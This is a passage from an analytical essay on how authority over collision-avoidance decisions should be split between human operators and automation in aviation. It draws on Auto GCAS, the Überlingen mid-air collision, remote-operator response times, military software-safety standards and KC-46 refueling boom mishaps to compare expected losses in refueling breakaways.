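The software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last for the reason shown by the earlier arithmetic. Fighter pilots constantly dive toward the ground and nearly always mean to. If the software mistook even a small share of those dives for emergencies, it would interrupt safe flying far more often than it saved lives, and pilots would switch it off.

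The system meets the second requirement mainly by acting very late. Aviation Today (2018) describes it as taking control only after the aircraft has passed the point at which a pilot could react. Flynn, a test pilot who had worked on it, told the magazine that extensive testing had pointed to a figure of 1.5 seconds. The delay also gives the software evidence about the pilot's condition, because a pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would have pulled up by then, and one who hasn't is probably in trouble. Host writes in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35A's system prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

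AOPA's *automation saves another pilot* shows how little a warning can do for an unconscious pilot. One F-16 pilot described coming round to a voice in his helmet screaming at him to recover, and thinking he was waking up in bed. He needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. While a pilot is unconscious, P(IA|warning) is zero, so a warning cannot prevent the crash.

Auto GCAS is what Inagaki and Sheridan call soft protection. It may start a recovery without the pilot's approval, but a conscious pilot who disagrees can cancel it. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a human must approve every action in advance, but it is compatible with a human having the final say. Its weakness is that a disoriented pilot may feel sure that the aircraft is level and override a recovery they need.

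The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The latest dated count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The head of its Israeli division said the system had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reported in December that Israel's F-16s would soon get the system. Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same numbers but still describes the F-35's adoption of the system in 2019 as a future event, so the count may be well out of date.

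The saves are good evidence that the software recognizes real emergencies, but a count of saves leaves out needless recoveries. Pilots' willingness to fly with the software is some indirect evidence that these are rare, especially as Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, told the agency that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. That resistance may have done harm if it contributed to delay. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, counted seven preventable crashes and five deaths since the project had started.

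Another concern is that people will stop paying attention. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators had this worry about cars, and that manufacturers limited automatic emergency braking to softening collisions it might have prevented. He replies that drivers would be risking their lives for no benefit if they relied on a system that works for only a few seconds in an emergency. This argument seems weaker for fighter pilots, who could gain something by watching a target a moment longer in a dive. A system that acts very late and pulls up hard probably makes that unattractive, but the number of crashes it has prevented can't show whether pilots pay less attention.

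### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, instructs the pilots to climb or descend but doesn't move the controls. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

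The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend, adding "expedite, I have crossing traffic" (AIN, *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*, 2008). A few seconds later, the crew got a TCAS alert to climb. One of them pointed this out, but another said that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, gives the timing of the Boeing crew's actions. The crew received an alert to descend 36 seconds before the collision and switched off the autopilot about two seconds later. They told air traffic control in Zurich that they were descending only 13 seconds before the collision. By then both aircraft had been descending for some time, and they collided at 34,890 feet.

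This is a more serious problem for final human authority than the case of the unconscious fighter pilot, because the Tupolev's crew were awake, had time to act and had full control of their aircraft. The premise about knowledge failed because the controller did not know what the alerts were and the crew did not know that the Boeing was also descending. A rule that the human decides would not have helped, because both the controller and the crew had a claim to the decision, and the crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and the alert.

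The BFU found that the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the operators' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the pilots had no clear rule on whether to follow the controller or the collision-avoidance system. It also blamed the company running Swiss air traffic control, which had for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* adds that the controller was covering two screens, that his phones were out of order, and that his warning system was offline without his knowledge. The last person to give an order can be held responsible for a whole organization's failures, as the controller was when the father of one of the victims later murdered him.

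In its *Investigation Report May 2004*, the BFU concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows is for the crew to follow the alert without delay and then report the maneuver to the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid a collision. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as accepting that a crew might have to depart from the controller's instructions on vertical separation. According to Code7700, the International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures now also give the alert priority over the controller's instructions, unless following the alert would endanger the aircraft.

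The rule gives the alert decision authority over climbing and descending, while the pilots keep control. The exception gives them a narrow right to refuse. The alert's authority is temporary and doesn't cover the aircraft's destination or route.

The rule works because each crew can rely on the other to follow the matching alert, so TCAS doesn't always need better information than the controller. A pilot who overrides an alert for a sensible reason may turn the other crew's correct maneuver into the wrong one. Inagaki and Sheridan's model doesn't account for this, because it considers one driver and one computer and leaves out what the other driver expects.

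A written rule works only if people follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, one crew first followed the alerts, then went back to following the controller.

A refueling breakaway resembles a pair of matching alerts, because the tanker climbs and the receiver descends no matter who calls it. If the receiver's computer started a breakaway, it would not have to predict which way the tanker would go, as long as the tanker's crew knew at once that the breakaway had begun.

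## Awareness of the situation against time to respond

Someone has to recognize the need for a breakaway early enough to begin it. Homan and Urzi listed situational awareness and response time among their factors, and when the receiver is uncrewed, the remote operator often has the better awareness while the onboard computer responds faster. An operator who knows that earlier readings were false can take that into account but acts late. The computer acts almost at once, but it may be responding to another false reading and correcting a drift that isn't happening.

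A rule that always gives the decision to the party that understands the situation best may produce the right decision too late, while one that always favors the fastest party may quickly produce the wrong action. How serious these risks are depends on what a party has to understand to make the particular decision and how many seconds are left.

### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, who was the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist when it published *Autonomous Horizons*, described situational awareness as perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen in the near future. *Autonomous Horizons* numbers these as levels 1, 2 and 3.

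A remote operator watching the drifting receiver has level 1 awareness when they see that the gap to the tanker is shrinking. Level 2 means recognizing that the drift is real, that the aircraft isn't already correcting it, and that it endangers the tanker. Level 3 means predicting where the receiver will be in three seconds if nobody acts. These levels match the three human failures that Inagaki and Sheridan describe: failing to notice, failing to understand and failing to predict.

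Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on people's awareness. Remote operation puts more demand on attention. According to the U.S. Air Force, remote operators lose the direct sight, sound and feel of the aircraft, so they depend entirely on displays that compete for their visual attention. A pilot aboard might feel a drift before any instrument showed it. The data remote operators receive may also be noisy or intermittent.

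The same document lists the information people and machines need about each other at each level, and the two lists are nearly identical. Both lists cover data validity and who is doing which task (level 1), how one party's actions affect the other's (level 2), and what the other party plans to do next (level 3). For the receiver's computer, level 1 would be the measured gap, the closing speed and an estimate of how reliable those measurements are. Level 2 would be classifying the situation as a real drift, a sensor fault or an ordinary correction, each of which calls for a different response. Level 3 would be calculating the receiver's future position.

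Level 3 is often easier for a machine than level 2. If the gap is 6 meters and shrinking by 1.5 meters per second, the computer needs only a single division to predict that contact will occur in 4 seconds. Classifying the situation is harder because someone must first give the software the right categories and a way to tell them apart. A computer can therefore go straight from level 1 to level 3 and predict a collision precisely from a false measurement.

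The U.S. Air Force hoped that future machines would use "situation models" to fill this gap. These models would combine data from several sensors, match the result to learned categories of situation, and track their own uncertainty. That would help with the drifting receiver if data from one sensor could reveal a fault in another.

Comparing the two parties' awareness level by level is more useful than comparing it overall, because the operator may be better at level 2 (comprehension) and worse at level 3 (projection), and a given decision may depend mostly on one of those levels. If the sensors are sound and the receiver is plainly drifting, a measurement and a projection are enough to justify slowing down. If the readings have jumped before, the decision depends on understanding why.

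### Where the seconds go

A remote operator's response time has five parts:

response time = detection + downlink + decision + uplink + aircraft response

Detection is the time needed to notice that something is wrong. Downlink and uplink are the times needed to send information from the aircraft to the ground and to send the command back. Decision is the time needed to work out what is happening and choose what to do. Aircraft response is the delay before the engines and control surfaces begin to change the aircraft's motion. An operator watching the display can't notice a problem until the downlink has delivered the information, so the downlink may come before detection, but the total time is the same.

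The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A receiver is 6 meters from its limit, which is the closest it may come to the tanker. It is closing at 1.5 meters per second and can decelerate at 1 meter per second squared. The earlier example of the drifting receiver ignored the distance an aircraft needs to stop. Here that distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

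1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 meters

The receiver must therefore start to slow within:

(6 − 1.125) / 1.5 = 3.25 seconds

The table compares the time available to respond with the time a remote operator takes, both over the data link and without it.

| Part of the response | Remote operator | Same person, no link |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Downlink | 0.5 s | none |
| Decision | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
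| Uplink | 0.5 s | none |
| Aircraft response | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Total | 3.75 s | 2.75 s |
| Compared with 3.25 s available | 0.5 s late | 0.5 s to spare |

The remote operator is half a second late, and the receiver goes 0.75 meters past the limit before it stops. Without the link, the same person would stop it in time. Someone on the tanker with a direct command to the receiver, like the one Hinchman's team built, would respond almost as quickly as a person with no link. The example's allowance of one second for both links is also optimistic, since the U.S. Air Force mentions lags of two seconds or more in the control of remote aircraft.

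The remote operator could stop the receiver in time if it approached more slowly. At 1.0 meter per second, the receiver needs only 0.5 meters to stop, so the time available is (6 − 0.5) / 1.0 = 5.5 seconds, and the operator has 1.75 seconds to spare. A slower receiver takes longer to cross the gap and needs less of it to stop. With these numbers, the remote operator can stop the receiver in time at any speed up to about 1.35 meters per second. A designer could therefore give the operator real authority by limiting the closing speed, though the approach would take longer.

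Fixed response times make this look more certain than it is. Someone who usually decides in 1.5 seconds will sometimes take longer, and a decision that took more than 2 seconds would come too late even without the link. The operator's better understanding also takes time to use. Asking the boom operator whether the receiver is really moving, and hearing the answer, could easily take all 3.25 seconds.

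The computer has time to wait, as Inagaki and Sheridan suggest. If the aircraft responds in 0.25 seconds, the computer can watch for up to 3 seconds, minus its processing time, to see whether an apparent drift was only one bad reading. But waiting would not reveal a steady sensor error, because the error would be in every reading.

### Letting the computer wait for the pilot

A remote pilot could keep the decision for as long as the situation allowed if the computer could estimate how long it is safe to wait. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) describes software designed to do this for an uncrewed aircraft that meets another aircraft in flight. This task, detect-and-avoid, replaces the lookout a pilot would keep from a cockpit. The remote pilot and an onboard system can each steer the aircraft away, and a separate program, the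 allocation agent, determines which of them has control. A signal's round trip over the pilot's link can take 0.2 to 10 seconds.

When no pilot command has arrived, the agent can either wait, keeping the aircraft on its course, or let the onboard system evade. Tabassum and Bai model this choice as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and earns a reward. The state consists of six numbers: the distance between the aircraft along two horizontal axes, their difference in altitude, their relative vertical speed, and the other aircraft's speed and heading. The other aircraft may turn, climb, descend or change speed, with probabilities that Tabassum and Bai set in advance.

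Evading earns zero and ends the process. With their settings, waiting for one second earns:

1 − min(1220 / h, 122 / d)

Here h is the predicted horizontal distance between the aircraft at their closest approach, and d is their vertical separation, both in meters. The reward is negative only if h is below 1,220 and d is below 122. Waiting is therefore not penalized as long as the aircraft are far enough apart in at least one direction.

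The model also has to consider what may happen later. In simplified form, the value V of a state s is:

V(s) = max{0, expected reward for waiting + γ × expected V(next state)}

The factor γ is less than 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Waiting is worthwhile if the second term is above zero. Tabassum and Bai use the solved model to calculate a "wait map", which gives the expected time in each state before the aircraft come too close. The times range from 1 to 40 seconds, and most are between 5 and 10. They are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other, because the gap closes faster.

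The agent lets the aircraft wait if the map gives at least 4 seconds and a separate projection shows no loss of safe separation within a set period. The projection matters because the map contains averages, and an average of 6 seconds can include cases with only 2. A refueling version would also have to account for stopping distance. At 1.5 meters per second, the receiver in the example reaches its limit in exactly 4 seconds, so the 4-second threshold alone would let it wait, even though it has to start slowing after 3.25 seconds.

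When a pilot's command arrives late, the agent checks whether it is still safe, and the aircraft follows it if so. Otherwise, the agent looks for a safe maneuver in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn instead of a gentle one, then for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and finally for any safe maneuver. This is a sensible way to handle some late overrides, because an outdated command may still indicate what the pilot wanted. It would help less with the drifting receiver, where the operator's last order was to continue and there may be no safe way to do so.

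Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 simulated encounters, each 240 seconds long, with and without the agent. With a delay that varied around 5 seconds, the agent reduced the onboard system's takeovers for lack of a pilot command from 87,153 to 10,278. The aircraft received about 16% more pilot commands, and there were no near mid-air collisions. The onboard system also stopped overriding available pilot commands, which it had done 7,564 times without the agent. But the agent replaced 68,019 unsafe commands, about 7% of those received, with blended ones. On average across the tests with the agent, 84% of the replacements kept the pilot's chosen plane and direction of maneuver.

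The estimated risk of losing safe separation was about 19% higher with the agent, although fewer encounters involved any such loss. This could happen if the losses lasted longer. Even the worst loss was mild by the paper's severity measure.

Tabassum and Bai classify the risk as "remote" on a Federal Aviation Administration scale of likelihood per flight hour. That label is doubtful because they divide the share of sampled moments at which the aircraft were too close by the total hours simulated, so a longer simulation would produce a lower number for equally risky flying. The setups can still be compared with each other, because they all ran for the same number of hours.

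A bigger limitation is that the pilot was also software. It imitated human response times but chose its maneuvers with an existing detect-and-avoid program called DAIDALUS, so it added no human knowledge. The simulation is decent evidence that an aircraft can wait for a pilot with little loss of safety, but it can't show how much better the decisions would be if a real person made them. The average deviation from the planned route was almost the same with and without the agent.

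### When people intervene

People can also misjudge an automatic system when there is no link delay. Jang (2005), in *Trust and Human Performance in Automated Formation Flight Station-keeping*, tested this at MIT with 20 students and research scientists. They monitored a simulated Boeing 747 flying behind another 747, with its wingtip in the swirling air from the leader's wing. This position saves fuel but is tiring to hold by hand. In an earlier flight test with smaller jets, pilots could hold it for only 20 to 30 minutes.

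Each participant watched a white cross, representing the wingtip, inside a three-dimensional tunnel of useful air. An automatic controller kept the cross in the tunnel, and participants pressed a key when they thought the controller was failing. A warning lit up when the cross went beyond 80% of the vortex area, but the controller often recovered from there. Participants also had to write down when the distance between the aircraft fell below a set value, so they couldn't watch the cross all the time.

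Jang varied how steeply the leader banked in turns (15 or 25 degrees) and whether the controller corrected errors smoothly or with visible oscillation. This gave four scenarios of eight turns each. In two turns of each scenario, Jang weakened the controller so that the wingtip left the tunnel.

Together, the participants caught 110 of the 160 real failures and missed 50, nearly a third. They also intervened in 105 of the 480 turns in which the controller was working properly, so almost half of all their interventions were unnecessary. They made 65 of these errors in the gentler turns and 90 in the steeper ones.

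The participants seem to have judged by position and largely ignored speed. Most interventions, correct or needless, came when the cross was between about 84% of the way to the tunnel's edge and the edge itself. Position didn't differ significantly between correct and needless interventions, but speed did. When people intervened needlessly, the wingtip was usually moving slowly because the controller was already bringing it under control.

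In Endsley's terms, the participants had level 1 awareness of position but were weak at level 3, projection. A wingtip near the edge that is moving outward at 1 meter per second needs intervention soon, while one that has almost stopped probably doesn't. The display didn't show speed directly, so participants had to work it out from two moving objects while doing another task. Jang recommends adding an arrow for speed and direction but did not test one. The warning, which came on at 80%, may also have contributed to the pattern by prompting participants to act soon afterwards.

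People also intervened later when the controller moved the wingtip smoothly. Jang interprets this as greater trust. If so, they trusted how the motion looked, because failures were equally common with both controllers. The simulation paused whenever somebody intervened, so some of the 110 correct interventions may have come too late to save a real aircraft. Trained pilots might do better, but they would also have trouble seeing a speed that the display didn't show.

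### Whether more information helps

Jang's results suggest that an operator could use more information, but each extra item takes time to read. In a NASA briefing to a Federal Aviation Administration advisory group, Shively and Fern (2016) described research on how much time the pilot adds to the process of staying clear of other aircraft. The research aimed to find the minimum information that a detect-and-avoid display needs, which seems a better aim than showing the pilot everything available.

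The U.S. Air Force warns that aids which recommend a decision can make people slower, because they weigh the recommendation along with everything else they know. Bad advice can also lead people into mistakes they would otherwise avoid. People do better with software that points out problems in a plan they have already formed, because it can't bias their first choice. This could work well at precontact, where the receiver can wait, but someone with half a second to respond has no time to propose a plan and review the problems.

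Information probably saves time when it replaces something the operator would otherwise have to work out. A speed arrow does this, and so does a predictive display, which shows where the aircraft is likely to be after allowing for the delay. In the example of the closing receiver, a half-second-old picture makes the gap look 0.75 meters larger than it is, and without a predictive display the operator would have to correct for that mentally. A scored list of possible maneuvers, however, gives the operator more to read and compare.

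Some information is useful only if it arrives early. The operator's knowledge of the earlier false readings is hard to use once the receiver is 6 meters from its limit, but at precontact the operator could tell the computer to distrust that sensor, or keep the receiver back until somebody had checked it. The computer should also share information with the operator. The U.S. Air Force recommends that people and machines share their interpretations and predictions as well as raw data, since they can draw different conclusions from the same facts.

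### Collision avoidance aboard large uncrewed aircraft

The US Navy reached a similar division of work for the MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Marcie Langelier of the Navy said the service planned to install ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. She said the system had to be onboard and automatic because aircraft approach each other quickly, and communication and processing take time.

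This was a design argument, not an experimental result, but simple arithmetic supports it. Two aircraft closing at 400 meters per second cover 1,500 meters during the remote operator's 3.75-second response. Refueling happens at much lower closing speeds but over much shorter distances. A receiver 6 meters from its limit and moving toward it at 1.5 meters per second has 4 seconds, the same as two aircraft 1,600 meters apart and closing at 400 meters per second.

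Langelier also said that the operator must learn of the maneuver as soon as possible afterwards, including how far the aircraft has left its planned path. During the maneuver, the interface might take some control away from the operator and even gray out information. This could keep the operator from counteracting the maneuver, which automatic ground collision avoidance must also prevent, but it could hide information that would show the maneuver is a mistake. Langelier wanted designers to decide when a person may override the system and how the system gets control back. The U.S. Air Force likewise holds that people should be able to see clearly what a machine acting by itself is doing and override it manually, though over a slow link they may not be able to override it in time.

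The computer need not have authority throughout the flight. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues propose that authority over keeping aircraft apart should move as a conflict gets closer. When one pilot operates one aircraft and the link works, the air traffic controller has the main role while there is plenty of time. The remote pilot takes over when the controller has too little time to assess the conflict and pass on instructions, and the aircraft takes over when the pilot has too little time to react. If the link fails, the aircraft has the main role from the start.

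The proposal is conceptual, and Sakakeeny and colleagues leave open the point at which relying on the remote pilot stops being safe. For a particular hazard, that point can't be later than when the time available drops below the pilot's response time. At 1.5 meters per second, the remote operator in the example needs the receiver to be at least 6.75 meters from its limit when the hazard begins, which allows 5.625 meters for the response and 1.125 for stopping. At 1.0 meter per second, 4.25 meters is enough. A rule that changes who decides at a fixed distance would therefore work poorly unless it also limited the closing speed. The rule would also need a margin, because operators and links are sometimes slower than usual. Reachable sets can be used to check that the margin covers every state the receiver could get into.

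## How the cost of a mishap bears on authority

A collision during refueling could kill everyone aboard the tanker. People often give this risk as the reason for keeping a human in charge rather than leaving the decision to a computer.

The high stakes of a collision justify reserving a decision for a person only if there is evidence that people make fewer serious errors in that decision than the computer does. If the remote operator misses more dangers than the computer, higher stakes strengthen the case for the computer. Requiring the computer to wait for permission also carries risk, because a receiver 30 feet from the tanker may collide with it while waiting.

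### Severity and control in the military safety standard

The US military rates the seriousness of possible mishaps under the standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition is MIL-STD-882E Change 1, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that Change 1 concerned harm to civilians and that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor was only planned at that time, and an Air Force safety supplement of May 2026 still cites 882E.

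The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which Change 1 amends, sorts hazards into four severity categories by the harm they could do. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical hazard could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal hazard could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

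For most hazards, engineers combine severity with probability to get a level of risk. For software, the standard instead combines severity with the amount of control the software has, because software's reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware" (quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools). The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, where software rated 1 needs the most checking.

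| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody can reliably detect a fault and intervene before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
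| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator's response | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | None of these | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific analysis or testing.

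The first two categories differ partly in whether the operator has time to respond. In the earlier example, when the receiver closes at 1.5 meters per second, the remote operator responds too late, so the software that controls the approach belongs in category 1. At 1.0 meter per second the operator can respond in time, and the same software could move to category 2 if the operator also has a source of information that doesn't depend on the software. A designer could therefore change the software's category by slowing the approach, without rewriting any code.

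But for a catastrophic hazard, both categories have an index of 1. Category 2 also includes a warning display that an operator must act on at once, so having a person take the last step doesn't reduce the checking that the software needs. This makes sense because a false display can lead a person into the same collision that a false command would cause. Under the standard, higher severity calls for more checking but does not determine who should have authority.

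### When a wrong action is expensive

In a 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose four functions EASA borrowed, judge a level of automation first by its effect on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. They accept highly automated decisions when an error would have minor consequences. If the consequences would be serious, they want the computer to advise at most and a person to decide. They are more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information, since a person can still question the result.

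Designers make an exception to human authority when a person cannot respond in time. If a nuclear reactor develops a serious fault, for example, its control rods drop automatically to shut it down.

This argument is much better than simply appealing to high stakes, because it considers reliability and time. But limiting the machine's power to act protects people only when acting wrongly would do more harm than failing to act. A needless reactor shutdown loses some electricity, while failing to shut down when necessary could do far more harm. Refueling is usually similar, since a needless breakaway wastes an attempt, while a missed danger may destroy two aircraft. The comparison therefore has to include the harm from each kind of error separately.

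### Comparing the expected losses

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) propose a way to decide whether a human or a machine should respond to a failure. For each, a designer estimates how often it would miss a real failure and how often it would respond to one that isn't there. The designer then combines these rates with the probability that a failure is present and the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes.

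The following example applies the method to a breakaway, using invented numbers. A "case" is a moment when the receiver's movement may be dangerous and someone must decide whether to break away. For simplicity, every missed danger leads to a collision, and a breakaway from a real danger causes no loss.

expected loss = P(danger) × P(miss) × cost of a collision + P(safe) × P(needless breakaway) × cost of a needless breakaway

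Danger is present in 1% of cases. A collision costs 1,000 units and a needless breakaway costs 1. The human misses 10% of dangers and breaks away needlessly in 1% of safe cases. The machine misses 2% of dangers, but it breaks away needlessly in 20% of safe cases.

H: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.01

Machine: 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.20 × 1 ≈ 0.40

The machine should decide, even though it gives twenty times as many false alarms. Suppose instead that the receiver is so short of fuel that it may not survive a second attempt, and a needless breakaway costs 200.

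H: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 200 = 2.98

Machine: 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.20 × 200 = 39.8

It is now much better for the human to decide. A collision is as bad as before and neither party has become more accurate, but a second attempt can no longer make up for a needless breakaway.

With these error rates, the machine has the lower expected loss whenever a collision costs more than about 235 times as much as a needless breakaway. Multiplying both costs by ten does not change whether the human or the machine has the lower expected loss. In the case with plenty of fuel, doubling only the cost of a collision raises the human's expected loss to 2.01 and the machine's to 0.60, so a higher collision cost widens the machine's advantage.

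A rule could let only the human operator start a breakaway, only the aircraft, or either one, or it could require both to agree. If their errors are independent, the four options compare as follows.

| Who can start a breakaway | Dangers missed | Needless breakaways in safe cases | Expected loss, plenty of fuel | Expected loss, short of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 10% | 1% | 1.01 | 2.98 |
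| Machine only | 2% | 20% | 0.40 | 39.8 |
| Either | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.23 | 41.2 |
| Both must agree | 11.8% | 0.2% | 1.18 | 1.58 |

When a needless breakaway has minor consequences, letting either the operator or the computer stop the refueling works best. This supports the practice of letting any crewmember call a breakaway, and is a reason to let the receiver's computer call one too. When a needless breakaway has serious consequences, requiring the operator and the computer to agree works better than leaving the decision to the operator. But there may be no time to agree at 30 feet. Their judgments also may not be independent if the operator's display and the computer depend on the same sensor, a problem shared by the two checks in Inagaki and Sheridan's model.

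### What refueling mishaps have cost

Recent accidents on the KC-46A show that a breakaway can be expensive. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) describes a KC-46A refueling an F-15E fighter over the North Atlantic in October 2022. The tanker was close to the boom's speed limit, so its pilot cut engine power without telling the boom operator or the fighter. The fighter then moved forward relative to the tanker at up to 1.73 feet per second.

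About three seconds later, the boom system disconnected automatically. The boom operator then commanded the boom up and in while its nozzle was still in the fighter's receptacle, and called a breakaway less than half a second after that. The operator's commands jammed the nozzle. The force on it exceeded the sensor's range, so the high-load warning disappeared from the operators' screens just when the load was greatest.

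As the aircraft separated, the stuck nozzle pulled the boom out to its full recorded length of 10.75 feet. The nozzle came free 3.7 seconds after the breakaway call, and the boom flew upward so fast that it exceeded a detection limit in its software, which switched off the boom's controls. The boom hit the tanker's tail 0.7 seconds later. The damage came to $8,307,257.93. The tanker lost one of its hydraulic systems but landed safely.

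The investigator attributed the mishap to force that the boom operator had unintentionally applied and to a limitation of the boom's control system. He also found that the software's shutdown had contributed substantially, because it disabled controls that could have slowed the boom. The shutdown removed the last means of limiting the damage, even though an automatic shutdown may look like the cautious choice.

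A similar accident happened in July 2025 with an F-22. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boom Operator and F-22 Pilot Errors Combined in $10 Million KC-46 Mishap*, the boom operator ordered two breakaways (emergency separations) before contact because the fighter's pilot, a student with 13 hours in the aircraft, couldn't hold position. Those breakaways apparently did no damage. After contact, the nozzle stuck and the operator ordered another. The boom wrenched free, struck the tanker's tail, broke off and fell into the ocean.

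The same order cost almost nothing in the first two cases but was part of a $10 million accident in the third. The investigators concluded that the nozzle would probably have come loose if the operator had waited. The technical instructions advise operators to neutralize their controls first if they suspect the nozzle is stuck, but that is hard to do when the receiver is still moving toward the tanker. Air Mobility Command, which operates the tankers, says an adjustment now gives boom operators more time to react in critical situations and a better view of the receiver's movements.

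The cost of a stuck nozzle varies widely. Defense One (2025) puts the repair after a November 2022 incident with another F-22 at about $100,000. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing KC-46A Pegasus 17-46028, Wednesday 21 August 2024* gives $14,381,303 for an accident in which parts of the boom fell from the tanker. By cost alone, the November 2022 damage was near the border between negligible and marginal, the October 2022 damage was critical, and the 2024 damage was catastrophic. A collision that killed a whole tanker crew would be in the same category as the 2024 accident, so the severity categories are too coarse to supply the costs in the comparison.

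TWZ's *KC-46's Refueling Boom "Nozzle Binding" Issues Are Costing The USAF* reports that none of these four mishaps killed or injured anyone. They are therefore evidence of what a damaged boom costs, but offer little evidence of what a collision would cost. They still allow a rough test of whether boom damage should change who decides. Suppose a collision would cost $235 million, counting only equipment. With the error rates in the example, the machine should decide as long as a needless breakaway costs less than $1 million on average. A $10 million boom would have to break in more than one of every ten needless breakaways before the human should decide instead. The true proportion is probably much lower, and counting the lives of the crew would strengthen the case for the machine.

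A fighter's need for fuel could more easily reverse the answer. After the October 2022 accident, the damaged tanker could no longer supply fuel, and its pilot told the fighters to coordinate with another tanker in the formation. The F-15E refueled from a different tanker and landed normally. If no other tanker had been within reach, losing the boom over the ocean could have led to the loss of a fighter as well.

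### When nobody knows the error rates

Designers seldom know any of these error rates, so a calculation to two decimal places could make guesses look like evidence. Real dangers are rare, so flight records contain few of them, and a simulator may not reproduce the surprises that matter most. The military standard does not estimate software reliability in the usual way, for much the same reason.

The choice between human and machine often doesn't depend on the exact results, although the objection is a good reason not to trust them. In the example with plenty of fuel, the machine could miss as many as 8% of dangers, four times the assumed rate, and still have a lower expected loss than the human. The same is true if it keeps its 2% miss rate and breaks away needlessly in up to 81% of safe cases, although it would then be too unreliable to refuel with. When fuel is short, its rate of needless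 breakaways would have to fall from 20% to about 1.4% before it did better than the human. A designer who doesn't know whether the true rate is 10% or 30% can therefore still choose the machine when fuel is plentiful and the human when it is short.

The answer is less certain if danger is rarer than assumed. If it occurs in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, and there is plenty of fuel, the human's expected loss is 0.11 and the machine's is 0.22, so the human should decide. A designer who can't tell which rate is closer to the truth needs more data, or a procedure that avoids the choice, such as holding the receiver farther back until somebody has checked the sensor.

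A rule that the human always decides assumes that the human's errors cost less in every situation, even if no one says so or estimates the error rates. Experiments can test this assumption. The people in Jang's formation-flight simulator made both kinds of error at higher rates than the machine in the example. Their rates don't apply to trained operators doing a different task, but a similar experiment could measure both rates in refueling.

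Measured rates would still be averages, and a failing sensor can change the actual rates during a flight. The expected loss is also an average, and Sheridan and Parasuraman consider other criteria for assigning authority as well. An air force might reasonably accept many more needless breakaways to avoid even a small chance of losing a tanker crew. It could account for that preference by giving collisions more weight, which again favors whichever party misses fewer dangers.

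## How the health of the system bears on authority

A failure in flight may change whether the human operator or the aircraft should make a decision, which is presumably why Homan and Urzi included the health of the system among their factors.

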